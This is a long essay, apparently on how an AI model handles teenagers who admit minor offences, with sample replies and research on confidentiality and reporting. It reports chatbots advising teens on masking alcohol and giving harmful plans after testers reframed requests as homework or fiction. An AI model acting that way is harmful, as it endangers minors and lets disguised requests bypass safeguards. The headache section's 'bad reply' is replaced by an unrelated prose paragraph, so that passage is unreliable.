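An assistant is right to let the remark pass when the user has asked about something else, the offence is over, the answer won't help the user commit another, and nothing in the message suggests need, pressure or danger. It also matters whether the user can still make amends, because the main harm Cheng and colleagues found was a weaker wish to do so. The reply should not reassure the user about the offence.

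B meets these conditions. Nobody lost anything when the writer drank four beers, so there is little to make amends for. The assistant should answer the question about the headache, including the signs that call for emergency help, without commenting on the drinking or on "before mum sees me". If the writer mentions being 13 or drinking like this every weekend, the drinking is a reason for concern, and the assistant should address it as well as the headache.

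Message A does not meet the conditions for letting the remark pass. It contains no other question, and an assistant that avoided mentioning the theft would have to treat "feel sick" as physical illness. The writer can still return the lipstick or pay for it, and seems to want a response to the guilt.

The right response would be less clear if the user had asked, "I took a lipstick from a shop last week, does dark red suit pale skin?" The shop has still lost money, but the theft was small and the user wants to know about a colour. The assistant could reasonably answer the question without mentioning the theft. Adding one sentence about paying for the lipstick would also be defensible, but adding a whole paragraph would be too much.

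## Counselling without lecturing

Message A calls for counselling. The point of raising the theft is to help the user, so the reply works if it leaves them better able to decide what to do next. For the lipstick, that might mean working out how to pay for it or whom to tell.

Moralising often uses the same facts as helpful advice. The price of a stolen lipstick is useful to a user who wants to pay the shop back, but it becomes a reproach in a speech about what theft does to shopworkers. One rough test is to imagine sending the same reply to a different shoplifter. A lecture would need almost no changes, because it is about shoplifting rather than the person who wrote in.

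Legal advice means applying the law to the user's own case, such as telling the writer of A whether to admit the theft if the shop asks. An assistant can't do this reliably without knowing the user's age and country. It can still explain that a shop may ban a customer or call the police, and suggest a solicitor or a free legal helpline if the police are already involved.

Help with evasion makes an offence easier to repeat or hide. The request about tags in C is clearly for this kind of help. B is less clear, because any hangover cure also makes it harder for the user's mother to notice the drinking.

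### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives its rule on illicit behaviour the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies building apps on the model can switch it off. The rule forbids the model from giving instructions or encouragement, or improving a plan the user already has. OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has declared an illicit aim would implicitly endorse it. If the model mentions consequences or alternatives, it must do so "without being judgmental, condescending, or shaming the user for asking".

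That rule is about requests, and the user in A doesn't make one. Some of OpenAI's other examples are more useful on tone. If a user is thinking of joining Islamic State, the model should discourage them in a "non-moralizing, non-lecturing manner", and it would be odd for it to be harsher with someone who took a lipstick. If a user writes that they want to shoot someone but asks for nothing, OpenAI prefers that the model suggest talking to somebody rather than just refuse.

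In another example, about when to speak up, a user on a video call walks away from a pan on a lit stove, and OpenAI wants the model to stay silent until black smoke appears. A headache after four beers is like the unattended pan, and a friend who won't wake up is like the smoke. But the assistant can't watch the writer of B, so it has to describe the danger signs in advance.

OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles in December 2025, after showing drafts to outside experts including the American Psychological Association. The company committed to putting teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encouraging support from people offline, treating teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. Its list of subjects that need extra care does not include shoplifting, but it does include "dangerous activities and substances" and "requests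 to keep secrets about unsafe behavior", and B touches on both. If there is imminent risk, the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

OpenAI revised the principles in 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should now not help an under-18 user hide symptoms or communications from a trusted caregiver. A sensible reading allows the assistant to suggest water and food for the headache in B, but not mints and a cover story to disguise the drinking. A stricter reading could rule out any help, because a headache is a symptom and the writer wants it gone before mum appears. That would be perverse, since it would leave a child in pain to preserve the evidence. The word "trusted" also matters, because some teenagers have good reason to fear the parent at home.

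Anthropic relies more on general values than on rules for particular offences. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, it lists lecturing or moralising when nobody asked, adding needless caveats, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence as familiar faults of an over-cautious assistant. It also asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing along with their immediate wants, and treats both flattery and paternalism as failures of care.

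In one of Anthropic's examples, which resembles C, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife but refuse if the user wants to kill their sister with it. Claude can also respond to the threat and stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims to have been joking. Anthropic also wants Claude to give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, even inside another company's app, which would cover the emergency advice in a reply to B.

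### What helps teenagers change

The best-tested alternative to lecturing is motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, at first for problem drinkers. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects the answers back and avoids arguing. The counsellor tries to help people notice a gap between how they behave and what they want, and voice their own reasons for changing, which counsellors call change talk. "Feel sick about it" in A is already change talk, while B and C contain none.

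*Effects of an automated digital brief prevention intervention* summarises several reviews of work with adolescents. One review of 24 studies found that brief interventions reduced drinking and alcohol-related problems for up to a year, with larger effects for motivational interviewing. Setting goals and weighing the pros and cons of change were particularly effective. Another review, of ten studies on illegal drugs, found that motivational interviewing changed attitudes but not drug use.

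Motivational interviewing has small effects. For young people with alcohol problems in emergency care, *Which interventions for alcohol use should be included* reports a standardised mean difference of 0.17 in favour of the counselling after 3 to 12 months (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.32). This measure is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. If drinking followed a bell curve, 0.17 would mean that the average person who got the counselling drank less than about 57 percent of those who didn't, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The background section of *Fresh Start* cites larger differences of 0.25 to 0.53 from comparisons with no treatment or a placebo, which would be about 60 to 70 percent on the same scale.

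But *Fresh Start* also notes that motivational interviewing does only about as well as other active treatments, and that newer analyses using individual participants' records suggest smaller and shorter-lived effects. Mun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) analysed such records from college students in *Brief Alcohol Interventions are Effective through 6 Months* and found that the benefit lasted through six months. In *Motivational Interventions for Reducing Excessive Alcohol Consumption Among University Students*, students' daily drinking fell slightly, but the weekly and monthly reductions were not statistically significant.

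A single conversation can still help. *Current State of Treatment for Alcohol and Other Drug Use Disorders* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 348 school leavers to one motivational session in their first year at college or to no session. Those who had the session drank less and had fewer alcohol-related problems six months later, and the benefit remained after two years. The evidence is weaker for teenagers just treated in hospital for drunkenness. Diestelkamp and colleagues, who analysed a Hamburg trial with such patients, called that evidence inconclusive in the *Proceedings of the 13th annual conference of INEBRIA* (2016).

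These results only partly apply to an assistant. The counsellors were trained, could hear hesitation in a voice and had a whole session, whereas a teenager reads a chat reply in 20 seconds. The trials also measured drinking and drug use, not shoplifting. The results are still a good reason to expect little from one reply, however well worded.

There is more direct evidence against confrontation, though it comes from adults. In 1993 Miller, Benefield and Tonigan randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a confrontational counsellor, a sympathetic one or a waiting list. The confrontational style produced more resistance. The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, but the more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65). This correlation may partly reflect stubborn drinkers provoking their counsellors into arguing.

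Shame also seems to do less good than guilt. Psychologists use "guilt" for feeling bad about an act and "shame" for feeling bad about oneself. Stuewig, Tangney and colleagues (2015) measured how prone 380 American children aged 10 to 12 were to each, and interviewed about two thirds of them again after they turned 18. As adults, the guilt-prone children used less alcohol and fewer illegal drugs and had less trouble with the law, while the shame-prone ones were more likely to use illegal drugs. The study measured temperament, not the effects of scolding, so it can't show that a shaming reply causes harm. But the writer of A already feels bad about an act, and an assistant has no reason to make them feel bad about themselves.

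In Cheng's experiments, criticism led to more apologies than approval did, which suggests that some disagreement can still be useful. It is most useful to someone who doesn't yet see a problem, such as the writer of C. The writer of A needs it least.

### How assistants have answered posed teenagers

In March 2023 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, told Snapchat's My AI that he was 15 and wanted an epic birthday party. The assistant advised him on how to mask the smell of alcohol and cannabis. OpenAI now forbids its models from helping teenagers hide this kind of behaviour.

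In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT by posing as invented 13-year-olds. One of them, a boy called Brad, asked what alcohol would get him drunk the fastest (*Why Parents Should Be Cautious*). ChatGPT typically warned the testers against risky behaviour, then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use or extreme dieting (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that when ChatGPT refused, the testers could get the information by claiming it was "for a presentation" or for a friend.

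The same group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested ChatGPT again in 2026. It set up four accounts with birth dates that made the users 13, in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and sent 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and illegal drugs. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41 percent of the first replies were harmful. The share rose to 82 percent after the testers disguised the requests that had failed, for instance as homework or fiction, so the second figure reflects what a determined teenager can get rather than a typical one.

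The group counted a reply as harmful if it contained enabling information, even alongside a warning. That is a fair way to score an answer to C, because a thief can ignore the warning. It also counted replies that presented the behaviour in a positive or normalising way, which is harder to judge. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) quotes the group's argument that the stakes are too high for safeguards "to fail even once". That standard is understandable for suicide methods, but an assistant could meet it for drinking only by refusing almost everything related to the subject, including help with the headache in B.

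The Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. For the prompts in this group about substance use, the share of replies naming a hotline rose from 4 to 58 percent. Across all 201, the share encouraging the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. Replies were still uneven. For example, ChatGPT rightly refused to help one tester get pills for exam week, but didn't suggest contacting an adult, a hotline or a doctor.

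Before the teen version launched, nearly every reply to these crisis prompts contained a question, and 28 percent ended with one. Afterwards, 13 percent contained a question and 2 percent ended with one. This is a loss for counselling, because an assistant that doesn't ask can't find out whether someone is pushing the writer of C into stealing. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds, so the teen version is not necessarily the cause.

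ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, although the Institute's experts thought none of the prompts warranted one. The Institute worries that teenagers will stop reading such referrals, so a reply about a stolen lipstick shouldn't include a hotline. After the launch, the replies became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. A reply to a possible 13-year-old should therefore be brief and use short words.

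### A reply about the lipstick

A good reply to A could read:

> It's still bothering you a week later, so it clearly matters to you. You can put it right. If you've opened the lipstick, the shop can't sell it, so paying for it is better than taking it back. You could post the money with a short note. You could also go in and explain, but the shop might ban you or call the police, so I'd suggest talking to someone you trust first, and to an adult if you're under 18. What's the worst part of it for you?

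The first sentence acknowledges the user's guilt without adding to it. It also avoids saying "it's only a lipstick", which would weaken the user's wish to make amends. The reply then offers two ways to pay and warns that one carries a risk. Simply telling a 14-year-old to go back and confess could send them to face a security guard alone.

Posting the money anonymously repays the shop and makes the next theft no easier. It also lets the writer avoid being identified, which someone could call evasion. Confessing in person may teach more, but that is for the writer to decide, preferably with someone who knows them.

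The closing question lets the user mention something worse than guilt, such as a friend who dared them to do it or a month of not sleeping. The reply is complete even if they don't answer.

A bad reply could read:

> Shoplifting is a serious crime, and honest customers pay for it through higher prices. A criminal record could lose you a job or a university place. You should be ashamed of yourself. Tell your parents today, before the shop finds you on its cameras.

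The writer already feels sick, and the lecture makes them feel worse without suggesting anything they could do. The warning about a criminal record is false for an 11-year-old in Scotland. The last sentence is the most damaging because it uses exposure as a threat and sends the writer to their parents, when the assistant doesn't know how those parents react to bad news.

The good reply suggests talking to a trusted person because advice makes going into the shop easier and safer. The user chooses whom to talk to and when. If they seem willing but nervous, the assistant can offer to help them plan the first sentence, which is often the hardest part.

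The assistant also shouldn't promise secrecy. In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it was non-judgemental and would not contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and parental notifications were on. Whether an assistant should also warn users that chats aren't confidential depends on who can obtain the chats.

### A reply about the headache

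B needs very little counselling about the offence. A good reply is mostly first aid:

> Sip some water, eat something plain like toast, and rest. Paracetamol can help if you stick to the dose for your age on the packet. Don't take aspirin if you're under 16. Coffee and cold showers won't sober you up, so don't drive or have another drink. If you feel worse, wake your mum or someone else at home. Call an ambulance if a friend from the party won't wake up, or if either of you gets confused, breathes slowly or keeps being sick. Lie your friend on their side and stay with them until the ambulance comes.

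Whether four beers call for emergency advice depends on who drank them. Four 330 ml bottles at 5 percent contain about 52 grams of alcohol. The Widmark formula, a standard way to estimate blood alcohol, divides the grams of alcohol by body weight in kilograms and by a factor of about 0.7 for men and 0.6 for women. Before the body has cleared any alcohol, this gives a peak of roughly 1 gram per litre of blood for an 80 kg man and roughly 1.9 for a 45 kg girl. The formula comes from adults and is only approximate for a child. Blood alcohol can also keep rising for a while after the last drink, so someone who seems only sleepy may get worse. That is why the reply mentions friends and tells the reader to stay with them.

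The reply suggests the mother because she is the nearest person who can help, not because the writer owes her a confession. This suits a 22-year-old as well as a 13-year-old. The reply includes "or someone else at home" in case the writer is afraid of the mother. If OpenAI treats the account as a teenager's, the Under-18 Principles favour going a little further, perhaps by offering to help the writer work out what to tell the mother in the morning.

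A bad reply could read:

An assistant should respond to a minor offence without scolding the user or helping them hide it. Suppose a user who may be under 18 admits to getting drunk last night and asks how to keep their mother from finding out. A reply that suggests mint gum, aspirin with strong coffee and a story about coming down with something avoids lecturing, but it helps the user deceive a parent and could harm them. Aspirin can irritate the stomach, especially after drinking, and is linked to Reye's syndrome in children and teenagers recovering from viral infections. The assistant should first ask how the user is feeling and explain which symptoms need urgent help, such as repeated vomiting, confusion or slow breathing. If the user is safe, it can mention the risks of drinking once, ask what worries them about their mother's reaction, and offer to help them plan an honest conversation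 with her or another adult they trust.

This reply is friendly and tells the writer what they wanted to know, but the aspirin could harm a child, and coffee can make a drunk person feel more sober than they are. The cover story is also risky, because if the writer becomes seriously ill, their mother will think it is flu. Refusing to discuss alcohol with anyone who might be under 18 would also be a bad reply, because the writer would still have the headache and wouldn't know the danger signs.

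### A reply about stealing every weekend

A good reply to C could read:

> I won't help you get past the tags. Stealing in a group, week after week, can get all of you into much more trouble than stealing once. How did it start? If you want to stop without losing your friends, I can help you think of a way to get out of going. If someone is making you do it, you can tell a teacher, youth worker or another adult you trust, who can help you get out of it.

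The reply opens with a one-sentence refusal. It says "stealing" where the user wrote "lift stuff", which is enough disagreement for someone who doesn't yet seem bothered. The sentence about trouble covers only the consequences. Explaining how shops catch repeat thieves would be a mistake, because it would also show the user how to avoid getting caught.

The assistant has already refused, so it can ask "How did it start?" without breaking OpenAI's ban on questioning about intent, which covers only questions meant to decide whether to refuse. The answer could change everything the assistant says next, because a child under pressure from others needs protection more than a warning.

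The assistant offers to help the writer get out of going, because the friends may be the main reason for the stealing. A small goal, such as missing this Saturday, is also closer to what worked in the alcohol trials than a general instruction to stop. A writer who enjoys the stealing and doesn't want to stop will probably ignore the offer.

A bad reply could read:

> I can't help you steal, and you must know it's wrong. For general interest, though, here is how shop tags work and what stops the gate from going off.

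This reply lectures the user and helps at the same time. OpenAI marks a similar reply as a violation in its bomb example, where the model refuses to help with the bomb but still calculates the volume. The bare "I can't help with that" that OpenAI held up as ideal in 2024 is much better because it reveals nothing harmful and insults nobody, but it gives a frightened 13-year-old no reason to write a second message.

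Some users will ask again with a new reason, such as a short story or a school project on shop security, and the 2026 tests suggest that this often works. An assistant should normally help with such a project, but after C it has good reason to keep refusing details about tags while helping with the plot. Teenagers may soon face tighter limits anyway. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to narrow ChatGPT's answers to teenagers about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless. If shop tags count as a security system, a 15-year-old who has never stolen anything may also find it harder to learn how they work.

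## How confidentiality affects what people admit

A 15-year-old who has a headache after drinking beer might worry that the provider will tell her mother. She can still ask the assistant how to get rid of the headache, but she will probably leave out the beer, and the assistant then has no reason to mention the danger signs after drinking.

The usual argument against alerts and referrals is that users who expect exposure stop telling the truth, so the assistant loses the chance to help them. The argument depends on confidentiality, a promise or duty not to pass on what someone has said. It holds only if users have some idea of what the provider does with their messages, say less because of it, and leave out things that would have led to help. Good evidence shows that fear of exposure makes teenagers say less, at least to doctors, but the evidence for the rest of the argument is much weaker.

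### What users believe about privacy

Most users know little about who can read their chats. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, only 25 percent knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats. Forty-three percent knew none of the six facts listed, which included that a company's employees can read the chats. DuckDuckGo runs a chatbot that it advertises as private, so it has a commercial reason to publicise these figures.

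Academic researchers have found similar confusion in smaller samples. For *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users, recruited through social media and acquaintances, and found that few paid much attention to privacy policies. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), an interview study about using chatbots for mental health, 7 of 21 participants wrongly believed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the main American law, covered their conversations. One of them had always signed confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms included something similar.

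Children may be no better informed. Most of those in Common Sense Media's census knew that chatbots might train on what they type, but they may not have known that a stranger could read it. For comparison, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) reports on surveys about monitoring software in American schools. Of the pupils who had signed a form to use a school device, 39 percent remembered that it covered online tracking. Among teachers whose schools used such forms, 65 percent said that it did. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit forums for teenagers and parents, reports that privacy was the AI risk both groups discussed least, although some teenagers pointed out that a chatbot used as a therapist owes them no clinical confidentiality.

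Users' ignorance of reporting policies weakens, in the short run, the argument that reporting discourages candour. If a provider quietly began reporting shoplifters, most users would keep confessing because they wouldn't know. They would stop once the first case reached the news, but the people reported before then would have had no warning, so their candour is a poor defence of reporting.

Users can respond to a provider's reputation without reading its privacy policy. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude for almost everything to do with mental health because of ChatGPT's reputation and a belief that Anthropic protected privacy better. Many American respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), however, discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT despite the reservations they reported.

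### What teenagers tell doctors

The best experiment on confidentiality promises is *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). Ford and colleagues randomly divided 562 pupils at three Californian high schools into three groups, and each group heard a different version of a recorded visit to the doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in the first version, promised it with exceptions in the second, and didn't mention it in the third. The pupils then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

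Among pupils who heard either promise of confidentiality, 46.5 percent were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, substance use or mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard none. The promises had a larger effect on willingness to seek care in future (67 percent compared with 53 percent).

A doctor's promise of confidentiality made about one more pupil in 13 willing to discuss a sensitive subject. More than half were still unwilling. Confidentiality matters, but embarrassment, distrust or not knowing the doctor may matter at least as much.

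In *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (2002), Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at the 33 Wisconsin clinics of Planned Parenthood, an American network of reproductive health clinics. They asked what the girls would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using all the clinic's sexual health services, give up some of them, or delay tests or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections.

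Eleven percent said they would stop or delay those tests and treatments, even though they were told in the survey that their parents would hear only about contraceptives. A provider's narrow exception to privacy could have a similar effect. A teenager who has heard that the company tells parents things may not remember that it does so only about suicide, and so may not admit to stealing a lipstick either.

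The Wisconsin figure probably overstates the effect of notification on teenagers in general. MDedge, a medical news service, describes a later survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states, in which about 60 percent said their parents already knew they were using the clinic. Most said that under a notification law they would keep coming or would use over-the-counter contraceptives such as condoms. An alert can't frighten a teenager much if the parent already knows, and some people who write message B will be in that position because their mothers bought the beer.

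Both Ford's and Reddy's teams measured what teenagers said they would do, and people often don't follow through. Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and found that behaviour changed by about half as much (a standardised difference of 0.36, against 0.66 for intentions). If the same were true of Ford's pupils, the promise of confidentiality would bring perhaps 4 extra disclosures per 100 teenagers instead of 7 or 8.

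Evidence about past behaviour agrees with the evidence about intentions, though. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* summarises a survey of 513 young people who had been in therapy, 39 percent of whom had never told their clinician about suicidal thoughts. The reason they gave most often was fear that the clinician wouldn't keep it confidential. In *Confidentiality in health care*, a survey of 1,295 American high school pupils, 86 percent of those with a regular source of care would go there with a physical illness, but only 57 percent would with private questions about pregnancy, AIDS or substance use.

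### What monitoring does to pupils

School software that tracks what pupils type resembles an AI assistant more closely than a doctor's surgery does. In 2022 the Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed 348 pupils at monitored schools. Forty-eight percent agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because someone might be monitoring them. Among pupils with learning differences, 60 percent held back in this way, compared with 45 percent of other pupils. Of all the pupils surveyed, 78 percent said they were more careful about what they searched for.

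Researchers call this self-censorship a chilling effect. Its size is uncertain here, because agreeing with a survey statement is easy and the pupils did not say what they had held back, which may have been only a joke about a teacher. Over the previous year, the share of teachers who reported monitoring at their school had risen from 84 to 89 percent, but the share of pupils who held back had fallen from 58 percent, perhaps because pupils get used to being monitored.

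If a provider told parents about petty offences, the effect on admissions would depend on how many users knew about the policy. As a rough calculation, assume that a quarter of users knew, like the quarter of adults who knew about subpoenas, and that half of those held back, like the monitored pupils. About 12 percent of admissions would then disappear. If everyone knew, the loss would be nearer 50 percent. These figures come from different groups answering different questions, so neither result is a forecast.

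A provider might not notice that a teenager has stopped confiding in its assistant, because the teenager can keep using it for other things. Pew Research Center found that American teenagers use chatbots mainly to look things up and to help with schoolwork.

Some users will go elsewhere instead of falling silent. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), a later report from the same organisation, found that 62 percent of pupils whose schools filtered the web had used workarounds. Switching to another chatbot is easier. A 14-year-old who no longer trusts ChatGPT with message C can paste it into a different app within a minute, and that app might explain the tags.

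### Telling a machine instead of a person

Assistants may start with an advantage over doctors, because people sometimes admit more to a computer. Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) tested this in a national survey of American adolescent males. They randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to either a paper questionnaire or a computer that read the questions aloud through headphones and let them answer privately. Those who used the computer were at least three times as likely to report each of three behaviours: sex with another male, injecting drugs, and sexual contact with someone who injects drugs. They were also more likely to report several other risky behaviours.

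Unlike the clinic studies, this experiment measured real admissions, some of them to crimes. But those three behaviours are uncommon, so a fairly small number of extra reports can triple the rate. The other group wrote their answers on paper, so the experiment also didn't compare admitting something to a machine with admitting it to a person.

*An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* describes a study of 368 adolescents in St Paul, Minnesota, who answered questions about drugs, sex, criminal behaviour and abuse. On most questions, those using paper reported more than those using computers. Among the computer users, pupils sitting very close to others reported the least, probably because they worried more about other pupils seeing their answers than about the computer itself. Anyone who admits to an offence on a shared family tablet or a classroom laptop also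 risks being seen by others, whatever the provider promises.

Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had adults answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen, and told some that a computer controlled it and others that a human did. People who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing and showed more sadness. They were more open because they believed nobody was watching, so users of an AI assistant may become less open when they learn that staff read flagged conversations.

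In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), the way a chatbot presented its memory also affected how participants felt about disclosing. They talked to it on two days, and it presented itself either as a companion that would remember them or as a stranger each time. The conversations were friendly and covered hobbies and loneliness, which is very different from confessing to theft.

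People also care about who might read what they write. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, describes users who turned to ChatGPT to keep their problems from other people but worried that the company's developers could read their chats. Most teenagers probably care more about whether people they know find out. The writer of B wants to hide a hangover from one person, their mum. A company reviewer who reads about the four beers and dismisses the case has invaded the writer's privacy, but an alert to mum would tell her what the writer was trying to hide. Alerts therefore probably reduce candour more than internal review does, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

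### How parents find out

The case for telling parents often assumes that parents who keep watch on their children keep them out of trouble. For years studies seemed to show this, because they found less delinquency among adolescents whose parents were good at "monitoring". But most of these studies measured monitoring by asking how much the parents knew, without checking how they had learned it.

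Stattin and Kerr (2000) studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents to find out how parents know what their children are doing. They separated three sources parents could learn from: asking questions, making rules that required the child to report back, and what the child told them. Parents knew mainly because their children told them.

Tilton-Weaver and Marshall write in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that later studies in the United States, Chile and the Philippines supported this. Parents found things out when adolescents told them, and parents who tried to monitor did not always learn much. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall also point out that Stattin and Kerr's original work described the children's disclosure as voluntary, though only one of its questions measured willingness, so some of those children may have talked because someone pressed them.

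Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006), in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior*, argued that the way parents bring up a child may affect how much the child tells them, so it was too early to conclude that parents matter little. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that anger doesn't help when an adolescent owns up to misconduct, and that adolescents hold back information partly to avoid unwanted control.

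Teenagers become slightly more private as they grow up. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, a meta-analysis of 31 longitudinal studies, found a small fall in how much teenagers told their parents (a standardised difference of 0.15) and a small rise in secrecy (0.19).

Parents normally learn about things like this from their children, and an assistant that helps the writer of B work out what to say at breakfast supports that. If an alert goes to the mother instead, she learns about the beer from a company, without her child's account of the evening, and the child learns that confiding in the assistant was a mistake. If she is furious, her child may tell her less next time as well.

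This is an inference, because none of these researchers studied alerts from a chatbot. Asking does seem to work for some children. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite an American study of younger adolescents in which mothers' questions were associated with a later fall in delinquency if the child spent a lot of time unsupervised or doubted that parents had a right to know. The writer of C may be such a child. But some parents can't ask about chatbot conversations because they don't know their child is having them. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that only 51 percent of American parents think their teenager uses chatbots, well below the share of teenagers who do.

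### Whether the lost admission would have led to help

Little is lost when a user withholds an admission that nobody would have acted on. For an admission to lead to help, the assistant has to notice what matters and reply usefully, and the user then has to act on the reply. No study has measured how often all of this happens after a petty offence. The tests of ChatGPT with fictional teenage users show that it often recommends talking to a trusted adult in a crisis, but they did not measure whether real teenagers then do so.

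Some evidence suggests that people who hold back need help more than others. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of interviews with 1,123 boys and 1,315 girls about why they had not sought health care. Boys who gave confidentiality as a reason were more likely to have severe depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and past suicide attempts. The interviews can't show whether missing care made these boys worse or whether troubled boys have more to hide. Either way, a policy that deters the users most worried about confidentiality will deter some of those in most danger.

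Fear of exposure doesn't necessarily stop the behaviour. The Feminist Majority Foundation, an American women's rights group, notes that 99 percent of the girls in Reddy's survey said they would continue to have sex if the clinic had to notify their parents. Many would have gone without care. Similarly, a teenager who fears exposure might still drink beer but not tell an assistant about it.

The harm from staying silent differs between the three messages. If the writer of A says nothing, the shop is less likely to get its money back and the writer stays miserable for longer, which is a real but modest loss. For B the harm could be serious, because the advice about a friend who won't wake up depends on the assistant knowing that there was alcohol. For C, silence adds little protection, though a provider might welcome it, because the assistant should refuse the request about tags anyway. Silence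 also removes the assistant's chance to ask how the stealing started.

### A promise with exceptions

Doctors usually offer patients under 18 conditional confidentiality, with stated exceptions such as a serious risk to someone's life, and rarely promise complete secrecy. Ford and colleagues also tested this conditional promise. After hearing it, 62 percent of pupils were willing to return to the doctor, compared with 72 percent after an unconditional promise and 53 percent when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality.

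| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Pupils willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% (93 of 175) |
| Promised it, with exceptions | 62% (122 of 196) |
| Promised it without exceptions | 72% (137 of 190) |

On these figures, the conditional promise kept about half the benefit of the unconditional one, but this estimate is shaky. A simple calculation from the counts puts the conditional promise's gain over saying nothing at 9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about minus 1 to 19, so the true gain could be zero. The 10-point loss from adding exceptions is better established. Ford and colleagues called for research into wording that would explain the limits without discouraging teenagers.

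Clear wording about confidentiality probably helps young people speak openly. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of children and adolescents with mental disorders, reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make adolescents more willing to raise sensitive subjects. Young patients tend to know that there are limits but not which subjects a doctor may pass on to their parents. A vague warning such as "we may share information where appropriate" leaves a worried 14-year-old to guess, and the case of the girls in Wisconsin who would have put off HIV tests suggests that many will assume their parents will be told.

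For an assistant, the promise would have to say where petty offences fall. A provider that had decided not to report them could write:

> We don't tell parents, schools or the police about things like shoplifting or underage drinking. We may contact someone if we think a person could be badly hurt. Our staff sometimes read chats that our systems flag, and a court can make us hand chats over.

The last sentence of this notice would put some users off, but leaving it out would be dishonest, and users who later discovered the omission would have good reason to distrust the rest. Few would read the notice in a privacy policy, so the assistant should also be able to say the same thing when someone asks "will you tell anyone?" It can do this only if the provider has put the promise in its instructions and keeps it.

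### From the clinic to the chat window

Some of the medical findings should also apply to AI assistants. Teenagers fear a parent's reaction in both settings, and a rule about one subject can stop them from discussing another. The findings apply most easily to drinking, because Ford's pupils answered questions about substance use. None of the clinic studies asked about shoplifting. Teenagers may expect a doctor to sympathise with a drug problem but not with shoplifting. If so, a promise of confidentiality could matter more for theft than the trials suggest.

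A doctor can personally keep a promise of confidentiality, but an AI assistant doesn't control the logs, the reviewers or the company's lawyers. Medical confidentiality is also backed by law and professional discipline, and breaking it could end a doctor's career. A chatbot conversation generally has no comparable legal privilege.

It is also easier to leave a chatbot than a clinic. A girl who stops going to the only clinic in town may go without treatment, but a chatbot user can open another app or a private window. A strict policy at one provider may therefore stop users from admitting an offence there without cutting them off from all help, though the quality of that help depends on where they go.

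A doctor can also ask the parent to leave the room, see that a patient is frightened, and book another appointment for next week. An assistant can't tell whether a parent is reading over the user's shoulder, and it has no way to ask again if the user closes the chat after one uneasy answer.

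## Keeping a record of the admission

Closing the chat does not remove what the user typed. The writer of message A may forget about the lipstick within a month while the provider still holds the admission in up to four places:

- Chat log: the conversation itself, which the provider saves with the account.
- Memory: details that the assistant carries from one conversation into later ones.
- Safety flag: a label or score that automated checks attach to a chat or an account.
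- Training data: conversations that the provider uses to build later models.

An admission can be recorded without anyone deciding to keep it. The software saves an ordinary chat whatever its subject, ChatGPT's memory picks up details that seem useful for later, classifiers check messages automatically, and OpenAI may train on a consumer's chats unless the user opts out.

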